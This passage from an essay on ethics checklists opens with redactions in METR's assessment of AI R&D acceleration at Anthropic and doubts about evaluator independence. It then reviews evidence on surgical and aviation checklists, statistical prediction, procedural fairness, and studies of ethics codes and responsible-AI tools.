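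The public still gets a document, but with redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at the company, a broader right than the narrow categories it announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

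Readers therefore have to trust the assessor, and some do not. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Funding is another problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

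Time on site also has a drawback that more money would not remove. An assessor who stays for years will learn which documents to distrust and whom to ask, but may also come to see risks as the company's engineers do and stop noticing what a newcomer would find strange. Bank regulators can rotate their examiners to counter this, but each new examiner then has to learn the bank again.

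## What standard procedures do better than unaided judgement

Pilots, surgeons and engineers can miss things in work they know well. Without a form, people often have no conversation about ethics at all, yet critics of ethics toolkits tend to compare a completed form with a good conversation among people who know the setting. Researchers in medicine, aviation and psychology have measured for decades what people gain from written procedures. Their results are the best evidence against the critics, though they are more mixed than admirers of checklists usually admit.

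### Three jobs for a checklist

In October 1935, the prototype of a new Boeing bomber crashed just after take-off in Ohio, killing two men, because the crew had not released a lock on the tail controls. The pilot was one of the most experienced in the US Army and certainly knew about the lock. Army pilots responded by writing short lists of the steps for each phase of a flight. These lists aid memory. The steps are known in advance and are the same for every aircraft of a given model, so pilots lose very little by using a list written elsewhere.

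Nobody can list all the risks of a new building before the design exists. In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), the surgeon Atul Gawande describes how the builders of a large block in Boston handled this problem. Alongside the schedule of construction tasks, they kept a second schedule of who had to talk to whom, by what date and about which part of the building. The second schedule prompts conversations, but the people who meet have to supply the content.

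A checklist can also leave a record, so that someone who was absent can find out later whether a step took place. Keeping this record can get in the way of conversation. An auditor with 400 files wants short, definite answers, while two engineers discussing a crack may need an hour and still be unsure at the end.

Ethics checklists are mostly meant to prompt conversation, the use of checklists with the least evidence behind it. As Madaio and colleagues point out, researchers have studied checklists extensively in aviation and medicine but hardly at all in structural engineering, where projects take years and seldom repeat. Most of the few studies in structural engineering are simulations.

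### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are reminders, such as checking whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour. Others prompt conversation, such as having everyone give their name and role and having the surgeon explain which steps could go wrong.

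In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

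The study had no comparison group, so other changes over the same period might explain the fall in complications. The researchers kept the study to less than a year to make this less likely. They also found that the fall did not depend on whether an observer was in the room. But staff knew their hospital was in a study, and people often work more carefully when they think someone is watching.

It is also unclear how the checklist helped. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. After the checklist was introduced, the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. At one hospital, the share barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better memory for those six steps cannot explain that fall. Team members may have communicated better, because every hospital had to start holding team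 introductions and briefings, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held them.

A much larger test took place in Ontario, which in July 2010 began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes for three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, changes small enough to be due to chance.

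The checklist may still have had a modest benefit. The margin of error for deaths runs from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, which is compatible with that but not with anything like the halving in the eight hospitals. In a reply published by Longwoods, a Canadian health publisher, people who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada, and so had an obvious stake in it, objected to the study's method and feared that the study would do patients a disservice.

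Later researchers used stronger designs. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the WHO checklist in random order across five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. At any time some specialties had the checklist and others did not, so a general improvement in care would have shown up in both groups. Alex Haynes, who had led the eight-hospital study, and colleagues (2017) compared 14 hospitals in South Carolina that completed a voluntary checklist programme with 44 others in the state.

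| Setting | Comparison | Deaths without and with the checklist | Complications without and with the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | Before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | Before and after | 0.71% and 0.65% (could be chance) | 3.86% and 3.82% (could be chance) |
| Two hospitals in Norway | Random order of introduction | 1.6% and 1.0% (could be chance) | 19.9% and 11.5% |
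| 14 hospitals in South Carolina | Before and after, against 44 other hospitals | 3.38% and 2.84%, while the others went from 3.50% to 3.71% | – |

The Norwegian result deserves the most weight because the checklist was introduced in random order. The South Carolina hospitals had volunteered for the programme and completed it, so they may have been improving anyway. Together, the studies make it likely that a surgical checklist can prevent a good deal of harm, but they also show that a government cannot count on this when it orders every hospital to use one.

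### Why the same list works in one place and not another

Almost all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in early 2013. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard who wrote an editorial about the study, doubted such figures, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* took its title from his doubts. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Patients whose teams completed it were much less likely to die, perhaps partly because staff skip the list when a patient is already in grave danger.

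Ontario's checklists were a record for the ministry as well as a tool for the surgical team. The province did not require team training before hospitals began reporting, although nearly all of them ran some educational programme. A coordinator, often a nurse, noted whether the team had completed the list. Nobody reading the completion rate could tell whether the surgeon had stopped to listen or kept preparing while someone read the items out.

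In intensive care units in Michigan, infections from catheters in large veins fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. Journalists credited a simple checklist of five steps, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular antiseptic. But doctors already knew these steps, and the programme had also given nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped one, put the supplies together on a cart, and reported each unit's infection rate back to its staff. *Reality check for checklists* (2009), an early warning by the sociologist Charles Bosk and colleagues, argued that people who credited the list alone were expecting a technical solution to a social problem. Peter Pronovost, who co-wrote the paper, had led the programme.

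In August 1988, a Delta airliner crashed on take-off at Dallas with its wing flaps retracted, killing 14 people. The crew had read the checklist, but when one pilot called out "flaps", the other gave the standard reply for flaps in the correct position. He had probably said it so often that he no longer looked before answering.

Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied how airline crews used checklists after several such accidents. According to Madaio and colleagues, Degani and Wiener found that the list itself was only the "outer shell" of the problem. Aircraft manufacturers wrote many of the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, or ran several together, and so missed steps that mattered. Degani and Wiener recommended fitting the list to the airline's way of working, having one pilot read each item and the other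 confirm it, and allowing changes after the list came into use.

Question D.2 of the Deon checklist covers fairness across affected groups. A data scientist who has answered yes to it for ten projects could answer yes for the eleventh without checking, as the Delta pilot did. The aviation industry responded to this problem by improving the checklist and the way crews used it, and no airline went back to relying on memory.

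Even a well-implemented checklist may not improve outcomes. In the BetterBirth trial, Katherine Semrau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 60 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India, to receive a WHO childbirth checklist and months of coaching, and 60 to continue as usual. Two months into the coaching, birth attendants were carrying out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% in the other facilities. But 15.1% of births in the first group ended in death or serious complications for the mother or the death of the baby, compared with 15.3% in the second. The checklist may have failed to reduce these harms because the facilities lacked the skills and equipment to treat life-threatening complications. Evidence that teams follow an ethics checklist likewise does not establish that it improves outcomes.

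### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have challenged local judgement more radically. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as which prisoners would break parole, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6 to 16%.

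Even a very crude formula can predict better than a committee. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared the two using graduate admissions at a university department in Oregon. The committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with how professors judged the same students several years later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dawes then put the applicants' test scores, earlier grades and the quality of their previous college on the same scale and added them up. An applicant one standard deviation above average in grades, average in the test and half a standard deviation below average in college quality would get 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. These sums had a correlation of 0.48 with the later judgements.

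Inconsistency explains part of the committee's poor result. Dawes also built a formula that imitated the committee by giving each piece of information the weight its members appeared to give it. The formula's correlation was 0.25, higher than the committee's own, because it applied the members' policy more consistently from one applicant to the next than they did.

More recent research confirms the pattern in hiring. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that when employers combined test scores and interview ratings by formula, the result had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance. When experts combined the same kinds of information in their heads, the correlation was 0.28, even though many of them knew the organisation and the job well.

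Meehl accepted that people sometimes know something a formula leaves out. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The colleague should ignore the formula. But people tend to see such exceptions too often, and if they overrule the formula whenever a case seems special, they usually do worse than if they had always followed it.

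These findings depend on two conditions. People must agree on an outcome to measure, such as repayment of a loan, and there must be many similar cases from which to work out which facts predict it. A bank's lending decisions come close to meeting both conditions, though the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Deciding whether a gap in error rates between two groups is acceptable meets neither. No later event will show that 5 percentage points, for example, was the right limit, and the answer depends on what the bank owes its applicants.

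Some ethical work involves predictions that a product team could check, such as how many rejected applicants will appeal or how many customers will misunderstand a warning. The research on formulas suggests that the team should write these predictions down and compare them with what happens, because confident people who know their product well are often wrong.

Dawes's argument gives less support to checklists like Deon's than one might expect, because he thought people were good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining the information. Deon's item D.2 identifies what a team should look at and leaves its members to combine the information themselves. A fairness threshold combines it for them, but whoever chose the threshold may have had a quite different decision in mind, as the history of the four-fifths rule in fairness software shows.

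### Who gets heard when there are no rules

Another argument for procedures concerns power and came from the women's liberation movement. In the late 1960s, many of the movement's groups refused to have leaders, votes or rules, which they associated with male domination. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970, the activist and political scientist Jo Freeman argued that every group has a structure, and that "structurelessness becomes a way of masking power". If a group has no formal structure, friends who already talk to each other outside meetings will make the decisions, even if they don't intend to. Other members will not know how to influence those decisions, or even that someone has made them. They also cannot remove the friends from a role to which nobody appointed them.

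She accepted that small groups that met to talk about their lives had done well without rules. Trouble began when members wanted to get something done together. She recommended that these groups assign specific tasks to specific people democratically, rotate the tasks, and share information as widely as possible. She expected informal networks to survive, but thought an explicit structure would make it harder for them to control everything.

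Her argument applies closely to the technology companies that Madaio and colleagues described in 2020, where a fairness concern might reach only the people sitting nearby. An engineer who eats lunch with the product manager can raise a problem there. A contractor in another city, or a new employee who is the only woman on the team, may have noticed something more important and have nobody to tell. If the procedure requires the team to discuss D.2 before launch and everyone to speak, the contractor gets a turn. Critics who favour situated judgement can overlook how often the people who were already comfortable in an informal setting prevail there.

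Procedures can also hide power. Someone has to write the agenda, and a manager who decides which groups count as "affected" may settle the matter before the discussion starts. But people can read a written rule and object to it, which is harder to do with an unwritten understanding among friends.

Uniform procedures also help decision-makers treat like cases alike. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, reports that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Each judge may have considered every applicant's circumstances with care, but two people with much the same story could expect opposite answers depending on which judge heard their case.

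No single judge could have seen this, because it became visible only when someone recorded the decisions in a standard form and compared them. In this case, legibility helped the people whom officials keep records on. A company with forty product teams may have a similar problem. If one team refuses to launch a model with a gap of 3 percentage points between groups and another accepts a gap of 15, the second team's customers have a complaint that only a comparison can reveal.

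Consistency is not enough for fairness. If all the judges had granted asylum to 5% of applicants, the court would have been consistent but might have sent many people back to danger. A bad standard leads every team that uses it to make the same mistake, whereas forty teams using their own judgement will probably not all make the same one.

### Standards that depend on local work

The sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg question whether standards and local practice are opposed. In *Standardization in Action* (1997), they studied hospital protocols for resuscitating patients and for treating cancer with experimental drugs. They found that staff still used discretion, constantly adjusting the protocols, working around parts of them and using them for their own purposes. They concluded that a protocol could work in many hospitals only because staff did this, and they called the result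 "local universality".

A cancer protocol might require a blood test on day 8. If day 8 is a public holiday and the laboratory is closed, a nurse who knows the patient and the laboratory will arrange the test for day 7 or day 9. A protocol that didn't allow this would lose the patient's data. Because everyone has the same schedule, the pharmacist can also prepare the next dose without waiting for someone to ask, and doctors in different cities can compare their results.

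This is close to Suchman's view of plans as resources for action, and it undermines the simplest version of the critics' argument. If all successful standards rely on local judgement, nobody can object to ethics checklists just because they rely on it too. The Michigan programme fits this idea well, because its leaders encouraged each intensive care unit to make its own version of the checklist from the same evidence. The eight hospitals in the WHO study also adjusted their list to their own routines.

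But changing the checklist itself may be the least important part of this local work. In Ontario, 79 of the 92 hospitals that sent in their checklists used a version from the same national institute, and nine had customised theirs. Urbach and colleagues found little difference in results between types of checklist, though with only nine customised lists they could easily have missed one. The finding still suggests that rewriting the items will do little for a team that reads them out without listening.

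Local universality does not fully remove the opposition. The nurse who moves the blood test knows what the test is for, sees the patient, and will hear about it if something goes wrong. A data scientist who adapts an ethics checklist may have none of these advantages. Moving the test by a day also preserves the point of the protocol, but some adjustments defeat it, such as writing down a result without doing the test. Timmermans and Berg explain how standards can work when capable people want them to, and whether an ethics checklist has such people depends on the company.

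### Do ethics artifacts change decisions?

Surgeons can count deaths. People who make ethics codes, checklists and toolkits have seldom counted anything comparable.

The evidence is best for codes of ethics. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues (2010) combined decades of research on unethical choices at work. They found no detectable effect of merely having a code after controlling for other features of the organisation, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Many of the underlying studies relied on employees' reports about their own behaviour and their employer, so the link may not be causal, but it agrees with the evidence from hospitals.

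In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer and to decide what they would do in 11 situations, most based on questions from an online forum for programmers. About half the participants read a short version of the code and were told that it was the backbone of the company's culture. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

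The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in any of the 11 situations. In one, participants could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office, and 84% of the professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code.

The experiment shows less than its title suggests. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so McNamara and colleagues tested what the text of the code adds to a general reminder. With about 50 professionals in each group, they would probably have missed any effect that changed fewer than a quarter of the answers. Reading a code once before a questionnaire is also very different from working for years in a company that enforces it.

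They did find that students who recognised a news story answered differently. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and the other students were more willing to do so. Those 19 may have differed from the others in other ways, since students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal. But the finding fits with the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which vivid stories helped practitioners think of more kinds of harm.

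A standardised document can also draw attention to problems that unaided judgement misses. Karen Boyd (2021) asked 23 people trained in machine learning to think aloud while they worked with a dataset that she had chosen for its ethical problems. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, a standard document describing the data's origin and contents. These eleven mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. This is direct evidence that such a document can help, but the sample is tiny, and noticing a problem in an experiment is easier than delaying a launch over it.

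Most makers of responsible AI tools have not looked for evidence of this kind. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, chosen for variety from a list of 243. It distinguishes usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the change its makers want). Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness. The rest mostly reported small studies in which individuals tried out a tool, often with a public dataset and away from their colleagues and managers.

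A usability test can even favour the worse tool. A team may well be annoyed by a checklist meant to make them stop and reconsider whether the bank should build a model at all, and give it a low score. A version that fits easily into their routine might score higher without changing anything. Software can also be easy to use but misleading. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model.

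Newer research has only partly filled the gap. In the first phase of *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026), 30 designers watched two videos about a new toolkit and rated how useful it seemed. The researchers rightly drew no conclusions about the toolkit's effects from these ratings. Nahar and colleagues' study is one of the better ones because they assigned their stories at random. However, they tested the stories as an addition to a standard form, so they cannot show whether using the form was better than using no form. Without the stories, participants listed an average of about 1.4 harms in one section of the form.

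The results also suggest that researchers who rely on volunteers may underestimate what a tool can do. Five of the 29 participants were already committed to responsible AI, and the type of story seemed to make little difference to them. The people who changed most had seen little reason to think about harm, and such people seldom sign up for a study of ethics tools.

Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education and medicine, where researchers have long tested new methods in very different schools and hospitals. A bank with forty product teams could copy the Norwegian hospitals and introduce a fairness checklist to a few teams at a time, in random order. It could then count how many models each team changed before launch and measure the gaps in error rates six months later. Counting changes alone would risk the mistake that BetterBirth exposed, because a team can change a model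 without making anyone better off. To avoid this, the bank would have to decide in advance which groups to compare and which errors do the most harm, and would probably need to ask some of its applicants.
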